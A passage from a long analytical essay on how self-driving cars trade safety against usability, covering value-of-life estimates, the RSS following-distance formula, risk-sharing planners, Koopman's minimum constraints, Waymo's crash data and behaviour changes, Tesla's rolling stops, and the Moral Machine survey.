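Slowing down is best here, and it stays best for any initial chance between about one in 14 million and one in 650,000. A careful human driver would probably do the same without calculating. A fuller calculation would include the passengers' discomfort and the risk of a rear-end collision.

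A car can't estimate such small probabilities for one particular woman, and even a fleet would struggle to measure them. If the 3,000 taxis imagined earlier each passed 300 crossings a day, and somebody with a phone stood beside one crossing in a hundred, the fleet would meet about 3.3 million such people a year. If the cars always drove on and the risk were one in 4.5 million, the company would expect less than one collision a year. Its engineers would have to work from near misses and simulations instead, and if their estimate were ten times too low, the car might slow down when it ought to stop.

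The calculation also adds the passengers' time to the pedestrian's risk as if one person bore both. A pluralist like Raz would object that the two have no common unit, which makes the exchange rate a political decision. American agencies have disagreed about such rates. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission withdrew it in February 2026, citing weak evidence, the risk of lawsuits and a mismatch with other agencies (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2026). Under the 2024 approach, a car would have stopped more readily outside a school than outside an office. Many people would want that, although they might not want to justify it by saying that a child is worth two adults.

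### The price implied by a speed limit

Legislatures rarely say how much saved time would justify a death, but their decisions can imply an answer. In 1987 the US Congress allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph, and forty states immediately did. *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) estimated how much time was saved for each additional death in those states.

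People slow down when a road is dangerous, for example in bad weather, so the raw data show almost no connection between speeds and deaths. The economists therefore looked only at the change in speed that came from the new limit. They compared rural interstates with similar roads in the same states on which Congress had not allowed the increase, and with roads in states that kept the old limit.

The new limit raised speeds by about 2.5 mph and fatality rates by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours, or more than fourteen years, for each additional death. At the average wage, this time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 prices, with a sampling error of about a third. The figure is an upper bound on the value of a statistical life in those states, because a state that valued a life above the time saved should have kept the old limit.

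This reasoning assumes that legislators knew what a higher limit would do and voted roughly as a typical driver would have wished. In a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), Ashenfelter and Greenstone defend both assumptions. They note that a widely distributed report had described the likely effects before the vote, and that no state later reversed its decision. Their estimates for individual states ranged from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, but chance alone could explain the spread. The average for all 21 states they studied was $1.14 million, while the three statistically significant estimates averaged $2.31 million. If journals had published only those three, readers would have thought the price was twice as high. The economists suspect that similar selection distorts other estimates of what people will pay for safety.

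American prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so $1.54 million then is about $3 million today, less than a quarter of the official value. Rising incomes explain part of the gap, but the rest is still large enough to change how a car drives.

But an engineer shouldn't simply use the lower figure at the crossing. On a rural interstate, the people who save time are mostly the people who might die. The risk they accepted for themselves is a poor guide to how much risk they may impose on a pedestrian. Legislatures also don't always choose speed. The Welsh parliament accepted longer journeys for safety in 2022, so a price based on past votes depends on which votes someone counts.

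### A formula for following distance

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). This method turns a few rules of careful driving into formulas, without using probabilities or prices. A car that obeys the formulas should never cause a crash, as long as other people behave within stated limits.

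Its best-known formula gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front. It considers the worst case within those limits. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. For a moment the car behind doesn't respond, and may even be speeding up. Then it brakes, but only as hard as it has guaranteed that it will. The gap must be long enough for both cars to stop without touching:

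*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *u* is the speed of the car in front, and *ρ* is the response time. The car behind may accelerate at up to *a* before it responds, and then brakes at *b* or more. The car in front brakes at *B* or less. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The car behind takes half a second to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² until it does. In that time it covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 43 metres. If the car behind brakes at 6 m/s², the safe gap falls to about 24 metres.

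Both gaps meet the model's definition of safe, so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either. With the longer gap, the car can respond with gentle braking, but it takes up more road and other drivers may keep cutting in. With the shorter one, it must brake hard whenever the gap becomes too small, which is unpleasant for passengers and leaves the driver behind less time to react. If every car is five metres long, a lane can carry about 1,500 cars an hour with the longer gap and 2,500 with the shorter. Someone has to decide how hard, within its physical limits, a car should be prepared to brake in ordinary traffic.

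The assumed limit on how hard the car in front can brake is also a choice. If that car hits a wall and stops instantly, a car following 43 metres behind will crash, because it needs 68 metres to stop. Allowing for this would reduce the lane's capacity to fewer than 1,000 cars an hour. Under RSS, a driver is not reasonably required to expect such a stop.

Van Praat's junction shows how much can depend on one assumption. The turn takes six seconds and the radar range is 180 metres, as before. If the model's assumed top speed for unseen drivers is 100 km/h, the car can go when its radar shows an empty road, but if the assumed top speed is 120 km/h, it can never make the turn.

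Standard 2846 from the engineering association IEEE (2022) lists assumptions that developers of such safety models, not only Mobileye's, must consider, including how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave. IEEE amended it in 2025 to add more scenarios and kinds of road user. The standard leaves the values of these assumptions open, so two developers could follow it while making different assumptions about how suddenly a person at the kerb might step out. A separate IEEE guide describes ways to choose the values and check them against different performance objectives.

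RSS reduces what society would have to agree on. People who couldn't agree on the value of a life might agree that a car should expect drivers to exceed the limit by 20 km/h. An inspector could also check a 43-metre gap with a radar, but nobody could check a probability of one in 4.5 million that way.

### Planning that spreads risk

A car that keeps a safe distance from everyone may still have several paths to choose from, and moving away from a cyclist may bring it closer to an oncoming van. In 2023, Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues in Germany published a planner that compares paths by how they affect everyone's risk. According to *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), the planner considers the total risk, how the worst-off person fares, equality between people, and who is responsible for the danger. It also limits the risk to any one person. The weights on these principles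 can follow regional guidelines.

Li and Okhrin adapted this approach to train a driving system in simulation. They define a person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, which increases with the person's change in speed. A pedestrian is much lighter than a car, so a collision changes her speed far more than the car's. Their score has one term for the average risk, another for the average difference in risk between people, and a third for the worst possible harm, however unlikely.

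The weights on these terms can change which path the car takes. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 1 and the pedestrian a risk of 5, in arbitrary units, and a second path gives them risks of 3 and 4. The first path has a lower average risk, at 3 against 3.5, but a larger difference between the two people's risks, at 4 against 1. If the average and the difference count equally, the car takes the second path because its score is lower, at 4.5 against 7. If the difference counts only a tenth as much as the average, the first path has the lower score, at 3.4 against 3.6, and the car takes it instead.

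Equality can also improve because somebody loses and nobody gains, a problem philosophers call the levelling-down objection. A third path that gives both people a risk of 5 is worse for the passenger than the first path and no better for the pedestrian, yet with equal weights its score of 5 is better than the first path's 7. A planner could avoid this by first discarding any path that is worse for someone and better for no one.

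Li and Okhrin's training rewards also turn values into numbers. The system earns 25 points for reaching its destination, and loses 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or driving off the road. These penalties aren't the full value placed on avoiding injuries, since a crash also forfeits the points for arriving and the training limits risk separately. But somebody had to decide that hitting a cyclist and leaving the road should carry the same penalty, which shows how casually a number with moral weight can enter the software.

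In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise Geisslinger's planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. Two road users can face different risks from the same manoeuvre, because one may be more fragile or know less about what the other will do. For example, a self-driving car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may be tracking both cars' positions exactly, while the other driver doesn't know it is there.

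The researchers tested a planner that can account for this. It repeatedly chooses a path that balances expected collision severity against progress along the planned route. They ran it with three definitions of risk. The egoistic definition counted only the risk to the self-driving car, the altruistic one counted only the risk to others, and the collective one averaged the two. They simulated 683 scenarios, 547 at T-junctions and the rest in merging or highway traffic. For the altruistic and collective versions, they also varied how uncertain other road users were about the car's next move.

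Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic version had the highest overall risk, because it exposed the car to much more danger without consistently protecting other people better. At the T-junctions, the collective car covered only about 1% less distance on average than the egoistic one, and it sometimes merged more assertively when other people could easily predict what it would do.

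These results are encouraging, but the tests were simplified. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and didn't react to the self-driving car, and the researchers assigned other people's uncertainty by hand because good models of it don't yet exist. They did not test the method with a pedestrian standing at a crossing. It would presumably make a car slow down for a woman absorbed in her phone, because she can't predict the car's movements, and drive more confidently if she looked up at it.

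The planner also leaves open how to trade safety against usability. Tolksdorf and colleagues multiply all risks by a weight that sets how much they count against the car's progress, and the experiment can't show what that weight should be. The collective version determines only how to compare one person's risk with another's.

### Ten thousand schoolchildren

The simplest numerical standard is positive risk balance, the German commission's requirement that self-driving cars cause less harm overall than human drivers. Koopman and Widen report that the German car industry has since treated it as the main test of acceptable safety. To apply it, a company divides the harm its cars cause by the miles they drive and compares the result with the rate for human drivers.

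Comparing the death rates of self-driving cars and human drivers is difficult because they often drive in different conditions. A new robotaxi on city streets in fine weather has advantages over the average human driver, who may be in a twelve-year-old car on a snowy country road. In Pennsylvania alone, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. Even a fair comparison of rates can mislead. Koopman and Widen imagine cars that cause 10% fewer deaths than the human-driven fleet, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking. Switching on the computer driver makes these cars more dangerous, but the overall death rate is still lower because the brakes prevent more deaths than the computer driver adds. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

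In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman objects to any single score, even one that could be measured perfectly. He imagines that self-driving cars replace every human driver in the United States and that annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children, each killed in a school-zone crosswalk by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that hardly anyone would find it acceptable, even though the cars would easily pass the test of positive risk balance.

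Koopman thinks that giving children's deaths more weight in the score would miss the problem, because in any weighted total a large enough gain for one group can outweigh harm to another. He asks whether a company that prevents a passenger's death could use that to justify running red lights, or whether a rich passenger in a hurry could pay to block a fire engine. In a less extreme example, robotaxis eliminate the risk to passengers but triple pedestrian deaths. Total deaths would still fall considerably, because pedestrians account for about 7,500 of the 40,000 American road deaths.

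The schoolchildren example is persuasive partly because the deaths seem so easy to prevent. Programming the cars to stop at red lights would cost almost nothing, so anyone doing a competent cost-benefit analysis would require it too. To isolate Koopman's objection, we have to imagine that no fix exists and that the only alternative is to go back to 40,000 deaths a year, some of them children. It is then much less obvious that a society should refuse the cars. But he is right that people reasonably care about who dies and whether the car was driving recklessly, which the death total alone leaves out.

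### Minimum constraints

Koopman would replace the single score with several minimum requirements, all of which a car must meet. He borrows the idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who used the word "satisficing" for setting a threshold for what is good enough and ending the search for improvements once an option passes it. Koopman compares the requirements to air and water. Someone shut in a room for days needs both, and extra air can't make up for a lack of water.

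His examples of constraints still contain many words that call for judgment.

| Constraint | Minimum requirement | What somebody must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No more harm than comparable human-driven vehicles | Which drivers, cars and roads are comparable |
| Defensive driving | Avoids crashes as well as a competent professional driver | Which crashes were reasonably avoidable |
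| No risk transfer | No substantive increase in risk for an identifiable group | How large an increase is substantive |
| No unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect of a kind that leads to a recall | Which patterns of crashes reveal a defect |
| Road rules | Obeys them unless circumstances justify a deviation | What justifies a deviation |
| Non-negligence | No behaviour that could cost a human driver a licence | How to count offences by thousands of cars with the same driver |
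| Industry standards | Meets safety and security standards | Which standards should apply |
| Transport system | Doesn't make travel as a whole more dangerous | Whether extra trips are worth extra risk |

The last constraint concerns the possible dangers of usability. Cheap and convenient robotaxis could draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are safer per mile, and encourage people to travel more. Deaths per person could then rise even if robotaxis were slightly safer per mile than human-driven cars, so Koopman wants to count deaths per person as well as deaths per mile.

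Constraints also weigh safety against usability, because every threshold implies a price for preventing harm. Suppose a regulator limits the risk of hitting somebody at a crossing to one in ten million, and is considering one in twenty million. Meeting the stricter limit would delay four cars by an extra second at each crossing, which costs about 3.7 cents at the official values. It would prevent one collision in about 20 million crossings, at a cost of roughly $740,000. If the regulator keeps the looser limit because the stricter one would cause too much delay, it has decided that preventing a collision isn't worth $740,000.

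Li and Okhrin's training method puts a number on this trade-off. It trains a system to drive well while keeping expected risk below a threshold. During training, the software multiplies any excess risk by a penalty and adjusts the penalty until the system respects the threshold. The final penalty measures how much driving performance the system gives up for a small reduction in risk. Economists call this number a shadow price. Whoever sets the threshold also determines the shadow price, even if they don't realize it.

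Engineering standards also assume that society has already decided which risks are acceptable. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, examine the definition of safety in ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle electronics. The standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts".

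Constraints are still useful because they let a regulator do the weighing in advance and in public, where people can object, instead of leaving it to the car at every crossing. They also bar companies from certain exchanges, such as accepting more pedestrian deaths in return for fewer passenger deaths, however many passengers that would save. Koopman wants the people affected to have a say in the thresholds, which brings back Himmelreich's questions about authority.

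Koopman's method treats any car that meets all the thresholds as good enough. Like the European benchmark, it therefore doesn't help people choose between a gentle driving setting and a brisk one if both are permitted. Putting a price on the trade-off could settle that choice. Society might forbid some exchanges and use cost-benefit analysis for the rest, much as D'Amato and colleagues let a car optimise comfort only outside the zone that it owes to others. This combination seems more promising than either method alone, although people would have to agree on both the thresholds and the price.

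### Why Britain declined a target

While the UK government was preparing its draft safety principles, a respondent and a workshop participant separately suggested a numerical standard. For example, the government could require self-driving cars to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to be as safe as the safest few per cent of them. The draft contains no such target, and the government explained why in its June 2026 consultation.

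Its main reason was a shortage of evidence. No company yet runs self-driving cars at scale in Britain, and the first trials will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Koopman and Widen put the British rate at about one death for every 192 million miles. To be 95% confident of beating that rate on similar roads, a fleet would have to drive about 575 million miles without killing anybody. Less serious crashes are more common, so their rates could be compared after fewer miles, but a software update could make the earlier miles a poor guide to how safe the cars are now.

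The government also doubted that it could find a good benchmark. Safety varies between types of road, official statistics miss some collisions, and problems with data collection in some police forces have made local comparisons unreliable. A target has to be strict enough to matter without keeping out cars that would save lives. Finally, officials have to decide whether to authorise a car before it has driven enough for anyone to tell from its collision figures whether it meets the target.

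These are good reasons not to set a target for outcomes, at least for now, but they are much weaker reasons not to set numbers for behaviour. Participants in the government's workshops tended to describe careful driving as a set of behaviours rather than as statistics, and some behaviours are easy to measure. An examiner could use a test track to check a car's following distance, or its speed as it passes somebody at the kerb, before the car carried any passengers.

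## How much usability safety really costs

Thresholds, prices and formulas matter only if extra caution makes the ride slower or less smooth. In 2020 van Praat assumed it would. He expected automated cars to favour safety over usability in most cases, and asked whether anyone would buy one "that keeps stopping for nothing".

People now pay to ride in driverless cars. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had reached 14 American cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Its paid trips rose from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to more than half a million in November 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars gave 4.08 million rides in California and drove 33.3 million miles, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of official figures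 from the state's utilities commission, in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo has roughly 4,000 cars in total and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was already giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

Some customers pay extra for a self-driving taxi. In spring 2025, the price-comparison app Obi collected nearly 90,000 ride offers in San Francisco. A Waymo cost $20.43 on average, against $15.58 for an Uber and $14.44 for a Lyft. Novelty and privacy explain part of the difference, but few people would pay more for a taxi that often stopped unnecessarily.

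Van Praat's claim about level 5 still stands, because nobody has built such a car. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute that American insurers fund, confirms this and classes Waymo's cars as level 4. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has to approve Waymo's operating limits, and a Waymo filing includes a map of the area the DMV approved in November 2025. Remote workers also assisted the cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 25 rides. Van Praat wanted cars to leave the hard cases to humans, and to some extent Waymo's do, although the human is in an office and usually advises the car instead of driving it.

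### A year with and without freeways

Keeping a car off difficult roads trades usability for safety, and Waymo's experience in 2026 gives a rough idea of how much usability is lost. The company halted its freeway rides in May and brought them back gradually from the end of July. By Hubbard's figures, its weekly rides in California fell from a peak of 330,400 in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then rose to about 357,000 in September. So losing the freeways may have reduced Waymo's rides by around a tenth. Summer holidays could explain some of the drop, and August stayed weak even though freeway access was returning. Avoiding freeways also makes trips slower for passengers, since ten miles take ten minutes at 60 mph and 24 minutes at 25 mph.

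Waymo made that decision itself. In November the DMV made a similar decision for the company, barring its cars from California's freeways because they had driven into work zones. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its cities. Here a public authority openly gave up usability for safety. But closing a type of road to a fleet is much easier for an agency than deciding how gently the fleet should drive on the remaining roads.

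### Safer than the average driver

If Waymo had made its cars usable by letting them drive dangerously, the crash records should show it. In 2025, Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They sorted crashes into eleven types and compared Waymo's rate for each with a human rate they derived from state crash records. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The British government's figure of 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians comes from this study.

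Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It uses human crash rates from the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. The counts include every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

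| Type of crash | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any airbag deployed | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Rear-end collision with an injury | 169 | 88 | 48% |

These gaps are too large to blame on the method. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, for example, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

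An independent study by IIHS researchers also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. From the crash reports that companies sent to the federal government between 2021 and 2024, the researchers counted only the crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers had over the same distance. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher than for humans. For crashes with injuries, the overall reduction was 81%.

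Robotaxis often have nobody inside to injure, which complicates comparisons with human drivers. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's recent miles had no rider. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines crashes of several companies' driverless cars that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Somebody was hurt in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with a passenger, compared with 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity. Empty cars can't explain Waymo's 82% reduction in airbag deployments, though, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat.

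A bigger gap in the comparison is that it covers too few miles to show much about deaths. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 of them die on the roads, so 271 million miles at the national rate would produce three or four deaths. Waymo has tried to address this gap by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. When its software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. These results are encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulation itself.

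The results also cover only surface streets, so they don't include the trouble in freeway work zones. None of the five areas gets much snow, but Denver, which Waymo opened to the public in September 2026, does. The results apply to only one company. The others don't publish how far their cars drive without a human, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Waymo becomes more assertive

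The comparison shows that a car can be usable and still much safer than the average human driver, but not what the same car would gain or lose by driving more gently. For that we need a case where a company changed how cautious its cars were, as Waymo did in 2025.

Sellers writes in *Robotaxi hooligans* that Waymo's cars used to hang back at junctions and give way at four-way stops like "the most deferential motorists on the road". The newer software pushes into gaps and pulls away faster from traffic lights. electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025) lists illegal U-turns, hard acceleration at pedestrian crossings and "California stops", in which a car slows down at a stop sign without quite stopping. Bindley describes a San Francisco man, Schreiber, who was walking through a crosswalk in front of a Waymo that started accelerating as soon as he had passed the front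 of the car. He guessed, correctly, that the company had made its software more aggressive.

Waymo made the change so that its cars would disrupt traffic less, and no public body decided how much more assertively they should drive. Traffic law covers stop signs and U-turns, but it was hard to enforce against driverless cars. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but couldn't write a ticket because it had no driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send a notice to the company instead. Traffic law is much less specific about what happened to Schreiber. Beyond the general duty of care, no rule sets how long a car should wait after a pedestrian has cleared its path.

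There is little sign that the change made the cars much more dangerous. The 56.7-million-mile study ended in January 2025, so nearly four fifths of the miles in the newer comparison were driven after that. If assertive driving had seriously endangered pedestrians, the reduction in pedestrian injuries should have shrunk, but it went from 92% to 93%. Waymo's collision rate in California, counting even the lightest contact, fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest of the seven quarters with comparable data.

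These numbers don't rule out a moderate increase in risk. Waymo pools data from every version of its software, and it expanded into new areas over the same period. Seven crashes with injured pedestrians are also too few to show a trend.

Still, extra caution could have prevented at most seven of these crashes. Suppose the cars averaged 15 mph and carried one passenger for half their miles. If they had driven 1% more slowly, passengers would have lost about 90,000 hours, worth about $2 million at the official American value of time. If a collision with a pedestrian costs $1 million on average, as assumed earlier for the woman with the phone, the slower driving would have been worth it if it had prevented more than two of the seven.

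This crude calculation ignores the delay to other traffic, other people whom slower driving might have protected, and pedestrians who had to jump back but weren't hurt. Still, it suggests that the drawbacks and benefits of a little more caution are roughly equal, so the choice isn't obvious. Both are small compared with the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

### A second and a quarter at a stop sign

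The rolling stops that Tesla removed in its 2022 recall involved an even smaller trade-off. The software let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the roads had limits of 30 mph or less. Assuming ordinary braking and acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, rolling through at 5.6 mph saves about 1.25 seconds compared with stopping completely and setting off again at once. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

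A full stop is most useful when the car has failed to detect somebody, because the software's own check doesn't help then. So the regulators didn't give up usability for nothing, even though the car only rolled when it detected nobody. State laws also require drivers to stop, whether or not anyone is around. Here a regulator used an existing public rule, although Tesla had first released the function to a small group of drivers in October 2020, more than a year before the recall.

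Tesla's other driving profiles have no such rule behind them. In October 2025 it introduced one called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others. The federal road safety agency asked Tesla for information. A human who supervises the car is legally responsible for obeying the speed limit, but Tesla decides which profiles to offer and the owner picks one, without consulting cyclists or other people on the road.

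### When caution causes crashes

Too much caution can be dangerous as well as slow, because braking that confuses other drivers makes rear-end collisions more likely. Among the larger groups of crash types in Waymo's data, rear-end collisions show the smallest improvement over human drivers, with 48% fewer crashes that cause injuries.

Jang's study helps explain this. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times one ran into them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. If we apply Jang's ratio to Waymo's 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, other vehicles would have hit its cars from behind in about 79 of them, and its cars would have hit someone else in about nine. Average human drivers would have had about 85 of each. Waymo's cars therefore hit the vehicle in front far less often than human drivers do, but other vehicles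 hit them from behind about as often as they hit human drivers.

That estimate is rough, because Jang's ratio covers several companies and stops at 2024. The estimate also relies on Waymo's adjustment for unreported human crashes. Without that adjustment, other vehicles would seem to hit Waymo's cars over a third more often than they hit human-driven ones. The airbag figures don't depend on the adjustment, and they show about 30 crashes where 28 or 29 were expected. Needless braking doesn't seem to have caused many rear-end crashes, though it may have caused some.

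Jang considers whether abrupt braking could distort the results and finds no evidence that it does, because driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when hit from behind. This is weak reassurance, since a car that brakes suddenly is often still moving at impact. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, however, the driverless car was stationary 65% of the time, against 6% for human-driven vehicles. Some of the driverless cars had probably stopped in an awkward place because the software could not determine how to proceed.

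Crash counts miss much of the harm caused when self-driving cars hesitate. If two drivers collide while swerving around a stopped Waymo car, Waymo's comparison leaves out the crash unless one of them also touches the Waymo. It also leaves out blocked traffic. In August 2023, the day after California let Waymo and its rival Cruise expand in San Francisco, about ten Cruise cars stopped in North Beach and held up traffic for about 15 minutes. Waymo's cars blocked junctions during a blackout in the city in December 2025. Stopping may be safest for the car itself but can leave an ambulance stuck behind it.

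So a company that makes its cars less cautious may be correcting a mistake or may be trading away safety. Here are invented figures for one car with three settings, with crashes per ten million miles:

| Setting | Crashes the car causes | Crashes in which others hit it | Total | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 2 | 9 | 11 | 20 minutes |
| Moderate | 3 | 5 | 8 | 18 minutes |
| Brisk | 6 | 4 | 10 | 17 minutes |

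Going from timid to moderate makes trips faster and reduces crashes. Going from moderate to brisk saves another minute but adds two crashes. All three settings would look excellent compared with human drivers who had 30 crashes, so that comparison wouldn't reveal these differences. Even the change from timid to moderate makes some people worse off, because the car itself causes one more crash even though the total falls, and the person it hits may be on foot.

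Waymo's change in 2025 may have been a plain improvement, a trade of safety for usability, or some of each. Giving way endlessly at a four-way stop helps hardly anyone, so ending it was probably a plain improvement. Accelerating as soon as a pedestrian has cleared the bumper looks more like a trade.

### Launching early or waiting

Society can also trade safety for usability by letting self-driving cars onto the road before they are as safe as they could be. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two policies across 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly the cars spread and improve. One policy allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. Launching early saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios in the short term and in every scenario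 in the long term. It saved thousands more lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

A simplified example shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads. Cars that are 10% safer and do a tenth of the driving would save 400 lives a year, or 4,000 over ten years. Suppose the experience gained in those ten years also made cars that are 90% safer available five years sooner. If those cars did half the driving, they would save 18,000 lives a year, or 90,000 over the five years. Nearly all the benefit comes from learning sooner, so the argument depends on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are on public roads.

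That assumption is plausible, but early launches can also backfire. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. If one company's bad crash delays everyone else, launching early could lead to more deaths. The model also adds up deaths regardless of who dies, which Koopman would object to.

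Deployment hasn't really tested the choice that Kalra and Groves described. Waymo's cars were already far more than 10% safer than average drivers in the years that IIHS studied, so their success doesn't show that less safe cars should have been allowed. They have also spread so slowly that all of Waymo's driverless driving up to June 2026 is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in one year, so it can have prevented only a few deaths. The case for launching early still depends on what happens when there are many more cars, and on whether other companies' cars are as safe as Waymo's.

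### Running the same cars at two settings

A company could measure the trade-off directly by running the same cars, in the same city and the same months, at two levels of caution. It could assign each car a setting at random every day, so that neither group got easier streets or better weather. This need not expose anyone to unusual risk, since companies already change how their cars drive with every software update; the experiment would add a record of what the change did.

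Trip times would show a difference within days. Crashes would take longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two crash rates *r* and *s*, at the usual level of statistical significance, each group has to drive about

7.84 × (*r* + *s*) / (*r* − *s*)²

miles, if the rates are crashes per mile. Suppose the gentler setting prevents a fifth of crashes.

| Outcome | Waymo's recent rate per million miles | Total miles needed |
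|---|---|---|
| Any contact | 6.0 | about 120 million |
| Crash with any injury | 0.67 | about 1 billion |
| Crash with an injured pedestrian | 0.026 | about 27 billion |

At the pace of Waymo's driving in California, the first comparison would take about eleven months and the last about 200 years. For pedestrians, researchers would therefore have to count near misses, such as emergency braking or passing someone closely at speed. They would first have to check that settings with more near misses also lead to more injuries. Simulation could help by replaying recorded encounters with a gentler car, although the simulated pedestrian may not react as a real one would.

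Tesla owners choose their own profiles, so comparing the profiles also means comparing different kinds of drivers. Impatient drivers probably pick the faster profiles and also pay less attention to the road. A fair comparison would have to follow the same owners as they switched between profiles.

The delay to other people needs measuring too. Waymo's cars carry cameras that could record how long the car behind waited at each needless stop. It would also be useful to know how long remote workers take to get a car moving again. California's utilities commission already publishes Waymo's collisions, empty miles and calls for remote help every quarter. It could ask the company to report these figures separately for each major change in how its cars drive.

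## Whether people agree on what the car should do

A regulator couldn't choose a setting from exact figures for delays and injuries alone, because the choice also depends on what people want from the cars. Van Praat thinks people want conflicting things. Researchers have asked millions of people how self-driving cars should behave, but few of their questions were about trading a little safety for a little time.

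### Forty million decisions about crashes

The largest of these studies is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. Visitors saw pictures of a self-driving car that was about to crash, for example because its brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The pictures varied nine factors, including how many people were in each group, how old they were, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

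Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones. Since every visitor had to spare one group, about three choices in four favoured the young.

The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster is mainly Latin America, plus France and some territories it has governed. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women over men.

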